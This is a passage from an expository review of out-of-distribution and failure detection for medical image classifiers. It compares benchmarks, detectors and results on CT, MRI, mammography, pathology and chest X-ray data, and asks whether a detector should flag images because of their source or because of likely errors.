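4. Treat the 150 numbers as a feature vector and measure its Mahalanobis distance from the training scans.

The ID scans were 883 chest CT scans with lung nodules, a fifth of them kept for testing, and 239 brain MRI scans with a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance. The table shows some of the AUROCs, along with those of MSP applied to a network that outlines the nodules or tumours.

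| ID scans | OOD scans | Intended difference | MSP | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | Chest CT with nodules, other scanners | Scanner | 0.505 | 0.994 |
| | Chest CT with COVID-19 | Disease | 0.797 | 0.996 |
| | Abdominal CT | Part of the body | 0.407 | 0.994 |
| | Head CT | Part of the body | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| Brain MRI | Same kind of tumour | Scanner and settings | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| | Another kind of tumour | Disease | 0.364 | 1.000 |

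The histogram separated the groups almost perfectly whatever the intended difference was. It contains some information about anatomy and disease, since a head scan shows no air-filled lungs and an infection can make parts of the lungs denser. But both groups in the first row are chest scans of patients with nodules, so the scanner, or something else specific to the dataset, more likely explains that result. The COVID-19 result may have the same cause. Frolova and colleagues acknowledge that those scans could differ from the ID scans in scanner and settings as well as in disease, and they call for benchmarks that separate these differences.

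In another experiment, Frolova and colleagues used histograms and a standard classifier to sort 359 brain scans of healthy people into six groups that differed in scanner manufacturer or scanning protocol. The classifier assigned 98.9% of the scans to the right group. Histograms work partly because the Mahalanobis distance weights the bins well. When they replaced it with the distance to the nearest training scan, the average AUROC on the CT tests fell from 0.996 to 0.926.

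The near-perfect scores do not reflect how much a shift affects the model. On the chest scans from other scanners, the measure of how well the network found nodules fell from 0.73 to 0.34. On the brain scans with the same kind of tumour but a different scanner, the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. The histogram detector separated both groups from the ID scans about equally well.

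### Fourteen datasets and 24 detectors

*OpenMIBOOD*, the benchmark that includes the surgical videos, compares changes of source with changes of content more directly. It tests 24 post-hoc methods on 14 datasets, grouped around three classifiers. It includes no chest radiographs, so its results apply to them only by analogy.

| Classifier's task | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
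| Find dividing cells on slides of one type of tumour | Two other scanners | Seven groups of slides of other tumours | Cervical cells and breast cells, with other stains |
| Name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery | Moderate or heavy smoke | Other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI | Another scanner, another type of MRI image | Strokes, brain tumours, CT | Heart and abdominal MRI |

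MDSEns, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, had the highest average AUROC on the near-OOD images, at 0.96. ViM came next with 0.81, followed by Residual with 0.80 and the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer with 0.79. MSP had 0.53, and energy, at 0.49, was no better than chance.

The ranking was very different on everyday photographs, with MDSEns averaging an AUROC of only 0.54 on the near-OOD images of a standard ImageNet benchmark. In general, feature-based methods did better on medical images and methods based on the classifier's outputs on photographs. The benchmark's researchers suggest that medical images may form more compact groups in feature space because they vary less in brightness and belong to fewer classes. Another possible reason is that medical datasets often differ in equipment and processing, and features may preserve those differences better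 than outputs do.

This explanation can be checked on the slides because the researchers knew which groups came from another scanner. The classifier labels each small crop as showing a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. In the table, the "usual layer" is the last hidden layer.

| Change from the ID crops | MDSEns | Mahalanobis, usual layer | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner (first group) | 0.986 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
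| Scanner (second group) | 0.998 | 0.603 | 0.550 |
| Scanner, institution, species and cell type | 0.990 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Cell type (first group) | 0.715 | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Cell type (second group) | 0.738 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

MDSEns separated the crops almost perfectly when only the scanner had changed. Changing the cell type and species as well made no real difference. When only the cell type changed, and the scanner, institution and staining protocol stayed the same, its AUROC fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. A threshold that caught 95% of the first group of such crops would also have flagged 84% of the familiar ones. (The paper describes its FPR95 as the error rate when 95% of ID images are accepted, but the percentages for individual slide datasets are multiples of 1/251, and there were 251 ID test crops. The researchers must have calculated it the other way round.)

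The average AUROC for all seven near-OOD groups, 0.92, hides this difference. Five of the groups involved a change of scanner or staining and had AUROCs of about 0.99 or more. Only the two groups without such a change tested whether the detector could recognise an unfamiliar tumour by its cells.

The researchers conclude that MDSEns owes much of its success to detecting changes of appearance, and they mark its results as potentially misleading. It is the only one of the 24 methods to use the network's early layers in this way, where such changes are most likely to show. Their setup may have strengthened this tendency, because they determined its layer weights using OOD examples from the same near-OOD groups as the test images. Most of those groups differed in scanner or staining, so the fitting would have favoured layers that reveal such differences. With examples that differed only in cell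 type, the detector might have done somewhat better on the last two rows.

The other two detectors in the table barely responded to the scanner, so a difference in origin doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. But on the brain scans, the Mahalanobis distance at the usual layer did respond to a change of scanner, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.55 for MSP. Whether a detector responds to the source therefore depends on the images and the network as well as the scoring formula.

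Differences in how the images were prepared may also have helped detection on the brain scans. The researchers removed the skull from most of the scans themselves, but the brain-tumour scans were released already prepared. MDSEns separated these from the ID scans with an AUROC above 0.999, and it isn't possible to tell how much of that was due to the tumours.

### When a bigger difference is harder to detect

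In the surgical videos, 19 of the 24 methods had a lower average AUROC on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD ones. The average fell from 0.50 to 0.33 for MSP and from 0.76 to 0.51 for the Mahalanobis distance at the usual layer. It rose from 0.97 to 0.99 for MDSEns, one of the five exceptions.

The content of the bowel images explains part of this. They show polyps, and only 10 of the 1,000 contain a surgical instrument. One of the classifier's labels is "no instrument", which is correct for nearly all of them, and the classifier gave this label higher scores on the bowel images than on familiar frames. The bowel images come from a different hospital, camera and operation, but the classifier has a suitable label for them, so scores based on its outputs look normal. A similar problem arises when a chest classifier labels a foot X-ray "no finding".

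This can't be the whole explanation, because the eye surgery videos do show instruments and most methods did poorly on them too. Residual had an AUROC of 0.95 on the robotic pig surgery but only 0.66 on eye surgery and 0.48 on the bowel images. The researchers chose the near-OOD and far-OOD groups by medical field, which is evidently a poor predictor of where the images fall in the network's feature space.

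The paper's results table also contradicts its text on surgical video frames with moderate smoke. According to the text, ViM did noticeably worse than Residual on these frames, but the table gives ViM 0.64 and Residual 0.39. If the table is right, adding the classifier's output helped, even though energy alone did very badly on these frames.

### How much of a high AUROC can come from the source?

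If every ID image in a test comes from one collection and every OOD image from another, a detector that responded only to the source would have an AUROC of 1.

How likely this explanation is depends partly on how much the content changes. Karimi and colleagues' detector, at its best setting, made few errors in separating frontal from lateral films from the same hospital, and a limb differs from a frontal chest film even more than a lateral view does. Wollek and colleagues' high AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance on limbs and other body parts is therefore probably due largely to the anatomy, even if the source of the images helped.

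There is more reason for doubt when the change is subtle, as with an unseen disease. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of test on ten medical datasets, including skin photographs, tissue slides and blood cells. In the first, the OOD images came from the same dataset as the ID images but belonged to classes left out of training. In the second, the OOD images showed other organs or came from other types of imaging.

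Their detector uses the energy score and a form of outlier exposure with artificial outliers. They made these by heavily distorting training images, for example by cutting an image into 16 pieces and rearranging them. The detector also learns to accept artificial examples near the edges of the known classes. When the OOD images showed other organs or came from other types of imaging, its average AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on all ten datasets. When they came from unseen classes in the same dataset, the average was lower every time, ranging from 0.71 to 0.98. The largest gap was on one set of tissue images, with 0.99 and 0.71.

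The gap can't be attributed to the source alone, because images of another organ also differ in content. Not every detector showed the gap, either. On skin photographs, a rival method that creates its artificial outliers in feature space had an AUROC of 0.55 for other types of image and 0.72 for unseen skin diseases. *OpenMIBOOD*'s slides are stronger evidence, because their content changed in a similar way whether or not the scanner changed. The AUROC was 0.99 for tumours photographed on another scanner, but only 0.72 to 0.74 when the scanner stayed the same.

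Scores for ordinary images from the outside source would help to show whether a detector is responding to the source or to what the image shows. Suppose a detector trained on NIH chest films flags 95% of the knee films from another hospital. If it also flags 95% of that hospital's normal chest films, the test gives no evidence that it can recognise a knee. If it flags only 5% of them, the same rate as for normal NIH chest films, the source is unlikely to be why it flags the knees.

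## Should a detector reject an image because another hospital took it?

Researchers disagree about this, so they can judge the same detector perfect or useless. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier trained at hospital A is correct on 92% of films there and 89% at hospital B. A detector flags all of the next 1,000 films from B and none of the next 1,000 from A. Rejecting the flagged films withholds the classifier's 110 wrong answers at B, but also 890 correct ones.

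The detector has an AUROC of 1 if films from B count as OOD, but all 1,000 of its flags are false alarms if they count as ID. Other researchers would judge it only by whether it flags the classifier's wrong answers, whichever hospital the film came from. The classifier made 110 errors at B and 80 at A, so the detector caught 110 of 190 errors (58%) and flagged 890 of 1,810 correct answers (49%). Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones is 0.54, barely better than chance. If the classifier had been only 50% accurate at B, the same flags would have given an AUROC of 0.75.

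### The case for accepting the film

Yang and colleagues start from machine learning's aim of building models that work beyond their training data. A classifier trained to recognise a disease should also recognise it in a film from another hospital. A detector that rejects the film withholds a diagnosis that may well be right, and it could reject nearly every film at a hospital that buys the software. Yang and colleagues therefore include covariate-shifted ID images in their tests, a setting they call "full-spectrum" OOD detection.

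They also argue that the usual tests wrongly reward detectors for picking up an image's style rather than its content. They computed a score from only the mean and standard deviation of each feature map in a network's first layer, which reflect style and very little content. With handwritten digits as ID and six other sets of images as OOD, this score had an AUROC above 0.997 on every set, so a detector could pass the test without recognising any digits.

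They then added other images of digits to the ID side, including 26,032 photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.99 to 0.40, and that of energy fell from 0.999 to 0.38. These results depend heavily on the added images, which made up 78% of the ID side. A small network trained on handwriting may also misclassify many house numbers, in which case a detector should reject them. Yang and colleagues' three metrics measure only detection, so they don't show whether the classifier was correct.

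Their own score, SEM, tries to subtract the style. If f stands for the features near the end of the network and g for the first-layer statistics, the score (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more unusual) is

s(x) = log p(g) − log p(f)

where both probabilities come from models fitted to the training images. Suppose a film from another hospital has a style 100 times rarer than usual, and this also makes its later features 100 times rarer. The two terms cancel, and the film scores as normal. A hand radiograph with an ordinary style and features 100 times rarer scores 4.6 higher than a normal film. The subtraction assumes that style and content vary independently, which was not true of Zech and colleagues' films, where the hospital's style went along with pneumonia.

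### The COVID benchmark

Yang and colleagues also tried SEM on their COVID-19 test. The training films came from BIMCV, Valencia's image bank, and included 2,443 positives and 2,501 negatives. The covariate-shifted ID films were 132 from a collection called ActualMed and 243 from Hannover Medical School. The table shows AUROCs with these films counted as ID.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
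|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID CT images | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| Hand X-rays | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Textures | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

SEM did best on the medical images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID films, it accepted 2% of the CT images and 15% of the hand X-rays. But it also accepted 86% of one set of photographs. This may be because a very unusual style makes the first term of the formula very low, which can offset the unusual features in the second. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that a change of style is sometimes enough to detect far-OOD images, and that SEM removes this information.

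The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.79 on the hand X-rays, yet it accepted all 200 of them at the 95% threshold. Both figures would make sense if about a fifth of the ID films scored as more unusual than every hand X-ray and the rest scored as less unusual. The films from the other hospitals are the obvious candidates. If so, the detector separated hands from the Valencia films quite well, and its benchmark results were worse because the Hannover and ActualMed films scored as even more unusual than the hands.

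The benchmark's main weakness is that all 375 of those films show COVID-19, compared with about half of the training films. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a detector accepts a healthy patient's film from another hospital. A detector that happened to score COVID-19 films as more normal than healthy patients' films would have an advantage on these films. A bad classifier could also get all 375 right by diagnosing COVID-19 in every film from outside Valencia.

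### The case for flagging it

*OpenMIBOOD* takes the opposite position, arguing that developers can't always achieve the generalisation that Yang and colleagues ask for. Medical training data are often scarce, or privacy rules make them unavailable, so a developer may have images from only one or two machines. Then a warning that the machine has changed may help more than another attempt to make the model robust. Such a warning would be useful for a model like Frolova and colleagues' chest CT network, whose score for finding nodules fell by more than half on other scanners.

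The benchmark's researchers also want to measure detection and generalisation separately. The full-spectrum test pools shifted images with familiar ones, so its single score mixes detection with generalisation. The researchers would instead test how well a detector distinguishes shifted images from familiar ones, and test the classifier on its own.

The researchers class brain CT scans as near-OOD rather than as a tolerable change from the MRI scans used in training. The CT scans show some of the same people as the MRI scans, so the labels "healthy" and "Alzheimer's disease" still apply. But shrinkage of the brain is harder to see on CT, and the researchers count a change as near-OOD when it is large enough that one would expect unreliable answers.

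That rule depends on an expectation about errors that the benchmark's main results don't test. They give the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, only for familiar images (0.82, 0.80 and 0.74 for the three tasks), so they don't show how much a new scanner or surgical smoke harmed performance. The surgical videos came from three hospitals, but the researchers excluded the two videos from the second and third to avoid unintended shifts. Those videos could have shown how the same operation looks elsewhere and whether the classifier still recognised the instruments.

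### Flagging wrong answers instead

On the third view, the source of an image matters only if it makes the answer wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) states this formally. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The paper calls this task out-of-model-scope detection, and it is a form of failure detection.

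Whether an image is outside a model's scope depends on the model. Two classifiers trained on the same films have the same training distribution, so an OOD test would use the same labels for both. But if the first misclassifies a film from hospital B and the second classifies it correctly, the film is outside only the first model's scope, and a perfect monitor would flag it only for that model.

This view is attractive mainly because it counts what a hospital cares about. It also covers errors on familiar films (the 80 errors at hospital A in the opening example), which an ideal OOD detector would let through.

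This definition requires more labelling. A film's source is already known, but counting the 110 errors requires a correct diagnosis for every film. The definition also gives an odd result for misrouted images. If a chest classifier answers "no finding" to a foot X-ray, the answer is arguably correct, since the image shows no lung disease. A perfect monitor would then accept the foot X-ray. To prevent this, whoever runs the test has to count every answer about a foot as wrong, which again requires judging which inputs belong.

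Researchers also measure failure detection in ways that are hard to compare. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes four separate fields that work on it, each with its own metrics and baselines. The field closest to the definition above, misclassification detection, measures only how well a score ranks errors above correct answers, not how many errors there are. If one classifier makes 110 errors in 1,000 films and another makes 300, their detectors could have the same AUROC, but users of the second classifier would probably see far more wrong answers. Another field, predictive uncertainty, aims for "meaningful confidence values". The paper objects that this conflates failure detection with calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

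A monitor in use can't compare the model's output with the correct answer, so it needs a substitute for that check. In aviation, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes counting an input as within the model's scope if the network's internal representation contains the features on which its output has been shown to depend. If they are missing, the system should discard the output. This applies the same term to a different test, because a model can have the right features and still give a wrong answer.

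### How much accuracy falls at a new hospital

The choice between these positions matters because classifiers do not work equally well everywhere. Azizi and colleagues measured how models' performance changed on images from new sources. The last column of the table shows performance after they retrained the model on all the available training images from the new source.

| Task | Move | AUC at original source | AUC at new source | After retraining |
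|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five findings on chest films | Stanford to the NIH | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK to Chicago | 0.870 | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| Swelling of the central retina | Thailand to Australia | 0.902 | 0.731 | 0.816 |
| Five-year survival, from bowel cancer slides | Same institution, later patients | 0.748 | 0.712 | 0.798 |

For the chest films, the share of patient pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in six to one in five. Even this increase left the model short of clinicians' performance, and it needed 1,179 labelled NIH films to reach the lower end of their range. For the mammograms, the share more than doubled, from 13% to 27.5%.

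Retraining a model on the new hospital's images helps show whether its performance fell because the images were unfamiliar or because the outcome was harder to predict there. Retraining removed the whole loss on the chest films, so the images contained the necessary information and the original model was failing to use it. On the mammograms, it recovered only 0.025 of the 0.145 lost. Unfamiliarity with the hospital's images was probably a smaller part of the problem. The cancers in Chicago may have been harder to predict, or there may have been too little local training data. A detector that flagged the Chicago mammograms would correctly identify images on which the model does worse, but a model trained in Chicago did only slightly better.

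In *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography* (2022), Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues compared machines as well as hospitals. They trained eight systems to locate masses on British mammograms from Hologic machines and tested them on five other groups of images. The table shows the share of masses that two of the systems found, with thresholds set to allow an average of 0.75 false alarms per image. For the last column, they first adjusted the grey levels of every image to match those of the training set.

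| Test images | Machine | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | Deformable DETR, adjusted grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (as in training) | Hologic | 90% | 95% | 94% |
| UK | Siemens | 89% | 96% | 93% |
| UK | GE | 39% | 77% | 93% |
| UK | Philips | 32% | 80% | 90% |
| Portugal, INbreast | Siemens | 45% | 86% | 97% |
| Portugal, BCDR | Siemens | 45% | 73% | 73% |

When the images came from a Philips machine instead of a Hologic one, Faster R-CNN missed almost two thirds of the masses it would otherwise have found, while Deformable DETR missed only about a sixth. This supports the point that the range of images a model can handle depends on the model. Rejecting every Philips image would prevent many misses with Faster R-CNN, but with Deformable DETR it would mostly withhold masses that the system had found correctly.

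The make of the machine was also a poor guide. Both systems did about as well on the British Siemens images as on the Hologic ones, but worse on both Portuguese sets, which also came from Siemens machines. (Some of the groups are small. The GE images contain only 85 masses, so the 77% could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 86%.)

The last column suggests that an image could be corrected instead of simply accepted or rejected. Adjusting the grey levels removed nearly all of the loss on the GE images and all of it on INbreast, without any training images from those sources. It did nothing for BCDR, which has the youngest patients. In BCDR, 55% of the masses are benign and about 15% are under 5 mm across, compared with 9% and fewer than 1% in the Hologic set. The masses may therefore be harder to find, although the BCDR images also come in a format with fewer grey levels. A detector that measured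 only grey levels might flag both GE and BCDR images, even though the adjustment helps only the GE images.

The choice of "unseen" data also affects how much performance appears to fall. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MammoDG*, trained a mammogram classifier on three collections and tested it on two others that they called unseen. Its average AUC fell only from 0.774 on the training collections to 0.759 on the unseen ones. But one unseen collection came from the same British study as one of the training collections, with different patients but machines from the same manufacturer. The other was INbreast, on which the classifier had an AUC of 0.789, higher than on two of its three training collections. The researchers also kept the version of the model that did best on the unseen data, so these data had already influenced the result. An older classifier did much worse on the same test,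 with its AUC falling from an average of 0.66 on the training collections to 0.47 on INbreast.

### Did unusual scans get worse answers?

If a detector's score rose with the risk of error, the three positions would largely agree on what to flag. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*. Their model outlines lung damage from COVID-19 on CT scans. They trained it on 160 scans from several centres and countries and kept 39 from the same collection for testing.

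The detector divides each scan into overlapping blocks, takes the features from the middle of the network and measures each block's Mahalanobis distance from the training blocks. A scan's score is the average distance of its blocks. The researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of the training scans. The table compares this detector with MSP.

| OOD scans | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Accepted, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP | Accepted, MSP |
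|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other public collections (70 scans) | 0.96 | 4% | 0.61 | 84% |
| In-house scans, COVID-19 (50) | 0.93 | 14% | 0.86 | 42% |
| In-house scans, other patients (50) | 0.92 | 18% | 0.87 | 62% |
| Test scans with added noise, blur and similar faults | 0.83 | 45% | 0.55 | 94% |
| Test scans rescaled, rotated or shifted | 0.89 | 24% | 0.56 | 89% |

González and colleagues judged the outlines by the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. They counted an outline scoring below 0.6 as a failure, because it gives a misleading picture of how far the infection has spread. Even a trained radiologist may miss these failures, because the damage can appear in many separate patches.

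On the two public collections, the Mahalanobis detector was the only one of seven methods that flagged all the badly outlined scans. But it also flagged scans that the model had outlined well. In one scan from the Radiopedia collection, the model found every lesion and added only one tiny false one, yet the scan's score was over the threshold. The detector also accepted scans from the original collection on which the model had failed because the lesions were very small or unlike those in training.

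The in-house scans are the clearest evidence that the score can reflect where a scan came from rather than how badly the model outlines it. The model did significantly worse on the patients without COVID-19, nearly all of whom had other lung diseases, than on those with it. Yet the two groups had similar scores, when a score that tracked error should have been clearly higher for the patients without COVID-19. The detector accepted nine of the 50 scans from patients without COVID-19 and seven of the 50 from patients with it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the groups also differed in when the scans were taken and how often each of three scanners was used.

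The results were more encouraging for artificially distorted scans. As González and colleagues made the distortions stronger, the detector's scores rose and the outlines got worse. Many of the weakly distorted scans that the detector accepted still had good outlines. An OOD test counts these scans as misses even though accepting them is correct under a failure test, so the 45% in the table overstates the harm. But the detector also accepted several distorted scans with bad outlines.

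A measure meant to capture the link between uncertainty and segmentation quality turned out to be misleading. It sorts the scans into ten groups by uncertainty and compares each group's average Dice score with one minus its average uncertainty. On the public collections, temperature scaling, a version of softmax confidence, had the lowest error at 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the Mahalanobis detector. Yet temperature scaling accepted 89% of the outside scans. Most of its uncertainties fell into a single group. If every scan had an uncertainty of 0.45 and the average Dice score were 0.55, the error would be zero, but the uncertainties could not be used to tell which scans had failed.

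González and colleagues defend the excess flags by arguing that it is better to doubt a good outline than to trust a bad one, and better to use the model safely on some scans than not to use it. This is reasonable when a radiologist can take over the flagged scans with little extra effort. It is less convincing for hospital B, where the detector flags every scan and the software is therefore of no use. González and colleagues recommend combining OOD detection with methods for finding uncertain answers on familiar scans, although the two such methods they tried did not predict the quality of the outlines either.

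### What the hospital already knows

Staff at hospital B know where their films come from without a detector. They can decide once whether the classifier is good enough to use there by checking its answers on a labelled sample of local films. If 89% accuracy is acceptable, flagging all 1,000 films for their origin only undoes the decision to use the classifier. If it isn't, the hospital should not use the classifier, or should have it retrained first.

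Detecting a change of source is more useful when nobody has announced it, for example after an update to a machine's image processing. *OpenMIBOOD*'s position seems right for this case, at least until someone has checked the classifier on the new images. But one alert would be enough, and monitoring batches of films may work better than flagging each one.

For individual films at hospital B, it is more useful to know which of the 1,000 the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a second detector flags 200 of them, including 80 of the 110 errors. It withholds 120 correct answers instead of all 890, and the classifier is right on 770 of the 800 remaining films, or 96%. This detector would appear to miss 80% of the films from B in an OOD test that counted them all as OOD.

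## What do tests built from other sources miss?

A hospital can usually look up which machine took an image, but not whether the image shows a disease the classifier never learned, because finding diseases is the purpose of the examination. Unseen diseases, implants and pen marks on the skin also occur in images from the hospital that supplied the training data, where there is no change of source to help a detector find them. Anthony and colleagues similarly test detectors on ink and other marks because records identify a new site or device but not the ink. In tests like these, most detectors do much worse than the best detectors do on limb X-rays, and some do no better than chance.

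### Four diseases left out of training

Cao and colleagues tested unseen diseases alongside easier cases, using four sets of ID images. The columns of the table follow their three use-cases.

| ID images and task | Unrelated | Badly prepared | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest films (NIH), 10 findings | Photographs, symbols, noise, limb X-rays | PadChest films: lateral, front-to-back, lying down, children | NIH films with an enlarged heart, nodule, mass or pneumothorax |
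| Lateral chest films (PadChest), the same 10 findings | The same | PadChest films: three frontal views, children | PadChest films with the same four findings |
| Retinal photographs, diabetic eye disease | Photographs, symbols, noise | Bad-quality images and other outliers | Images from a glaucoma collection |
| Lymph-node tissue, cancer | Photographs, symbols, noise, blood cells | Other tissue, some with other dyes | None |

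They split each ID set at random into three parts, one each for training the classifier, setting up the detector and running the final test. They used different groups of OOD images for set-up and testing. The badly prepared chest films and the unseen diseases each formed only four groups, so they set up the detector on one group, tested it on the other three, and rotated the groups. For example, they might set a detector's threshold using films with an enlarged heart, then test it on films with nodules, masses and pneumothoraces. They ran ten trials of each test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

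The detectors included MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, several kinds of reconstruction error and a nearest-neighbour comparison of raw pixels. Another was a simple binary classifier, trained on the set-up images to separate ID from OOD using the diagnostic network's features.

Many of these detectors handled the unrelated and badly prepared images adequately in both chest tests and the retinal test. On the four unseen diseases, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing, whether the films were frontal or lateral. The binary classifier had the best average accuracy across eleven tests, and Cao and colleagues recommend it as the default. But only two of those tests involve unseen chest diseases, and it failed both.

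The change from NIH to PadChest films may have helped the detectors in the frontal test, but it doesn't fully explain their success. Many of them also caught the badly prepared films in the lateral test, where the training films came from PadChest too. A frontal film differs from a lateral one almost everywhere, while a small pneumothorax may change only a strip along the edge of one lung.

Parts of the set-up made unseen diseases harder to detect than necessary. A binary classifier trained to flag enlarged hearts is unlikely to flag a pneumothorax. Cao and colleagues also shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels for the autoencoders, the networks that compress and rebuild them. If a film covers 35 cm of the body, each pixel is then more than 5 mm wide, and a 1 cm nodule is about two pixels across. The shrinking can't explain why the detectors based on the diagnostic classifier also failed, since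 they didn't use the autoencoders.

### Could the labels be to blame?

The NIH labels come from software that read radiologists' reports, so some films in the unseen-disease groups may not show the disease, and some ID films may show it without a label. Suppose a is the share of OOD films without the disease and b the share of ID films with it. If wrongly labelled films otherwise look like correctly labelled ones, then

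measured accuracy = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true accuracy − 0.5)

With a at 30% and b at 5%, a detector that was really 90% accurate would appear to be 76% accurate. It would appear no better than chance only if a and b added up to 100%. Wrong labels could also have made the detectors themselves worse, because the detectors learned from them during set-up, but wrong labels seem unlikely to make a good detector look no better than chance.

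Radiologists reject many suspected findings when they look at the films. In *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reviewed 159 NIH films that might show at least one of six findings, such as a goitre or scoliosis. At least two of the three confirmed a finding in only 79 films. None of the six findings is among the 14 NIH labels, so these figures don't give an error rate for those labels.

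Overlapping findings are a different problem. A film with a pneumothorax may also show fluid around the lung, which the classifier was trained to recognize. The classifier can then identify the fluid correctly and with high confidence, and MSP will rate the film as familiar. Cao and colleagues don't say how they handled films that showed both a finding from the training data and an unseen one.

*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) used only CheXpert films that were not labelled with both known and unseen findings. The first classifier distinguished an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax, and the OOD films showed fractures. The second distinguished lung opacity from fluid around the lungs, and the OOD films showed fractures or pneumonia. The table gives their AUROCs and the results for a classifier of everyday photographs tested on house numbers.

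| Detector | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| MSP, several classifiers averaged | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

Three of the four detectors did badly on the chest films even without labelled overlaps, so overlap can't be the main reason that unseen diseases are hard to detect. The second test may still contain some overlap that the labels don't show, because pneumonia usually appears as a lung opacity, which the classifier had learned to recognise.

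ODIN is the exception. It first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max_c p_c)

The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether each pixel should become brighter or darker, and ε sets the size of the change. The score is the MSP of x′, usually computed with a temperature that spreads out the softmax values. ODIN relies on this change raising confidence more for ID images than for OOD ones.

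Berger and colleagues showed that a detector can sometimes find unseen diseases in films from the training hospital. It is unclear how far this extends, since Cao and colleagues also tested ODIN and it failed on their unseen diseases. Berger and colleagues' classifiers chose between only two findings, compared with ten in the benchmark, which may have made the task easier. ODIN's changes to the pixels made their classifiers extremely confident about every film. That doesn't affect AUROC, but a hospital would have to choose a threshold among nearly identical scores. Berger and colleagues found that a temperature of 5 spread the scores out without changing their order.

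### Unfamiliar or just ill?

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested six unseen diseases with more reliable labels, which came from radiologists who had looked at the films. They trained a model on CheXpert films that showed no disease and films that showed consolidation, fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. They left out every film labelled with any of the six unseen diseases, which included fractures and pneumothorax. They measured how well the model separated test films with any disease from films with none.

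The AUC was 0.968 when patients had only known diseases and 0.937 when they had only unseen ones. When both kinds appeared in the same film, the AUC was 0.997, so including these films in a test of unseen diseases would make the task look easier than it is. A comparison model trained on all the diseases scored 0.957 on films with only unseen diseases.

The fall in AUC from 0.957 to 0.937 suggests that the model separates films showing unseen diseases from healthy ones slightly less well. Shi and colleagues go further and conclude that models tend to classify unseen diseases as "no disease", but an AUC doesn't show how many of these films would fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

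These scores are much better than Cao and colleagues' results because the task is different. To separate a new disease from a healthy chest, a model only has to detect an abnormality. An OOD detector also has to accept patients with known diseases, so it must tell new diseases from known ones.

Shi and colleagues then trained detectors for the unseen diseases, using the models' features and 200 labelled examinations. Features from the model that had not been trained on these diseases gave an AUC of 0.87. But the 200 examinations included the same six diseases as the test, so the detector itself had been trained on them. Features from a model trained only to tell ill patients from healthy ones gave a slightly higher AUC, 0.88, which suggests that the detectors may have responded largely to illness in general.

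Dong and colleagues' 2026 competition mostly used films from a single hospital. Teams trained their models on PadChest films and then had to recognise six findings for which they had received no labels. The test set contained 305 PadChest films and the 79 confirmed NIH films. The winning team had an AUROC of 0.81 on these six findings, compared with 0.93 on 30 known findings. The next two teams had 0.67 and 0.59, and the other four were close to chance.

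An AUROC of 0.81 in the competition measures how well a model could tell which of the six findings a film showed. It doesn't measure whether a detector can notice an unfamiliar film, because the teams knew the names of the findings and every test film showed at least one of them. The training films may also have contained these findings, which Dong and colleagues describe as out-of-distribution, because the organisers seem to have withheld only the labels.

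Other new tests may still change the source along with the disease. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses NIH films with other findings as near-OOD images for a pneumonia classifier. The classifier's training images come from several public collections, so a detector might do well by recognising NIH films.

### Pacemakers

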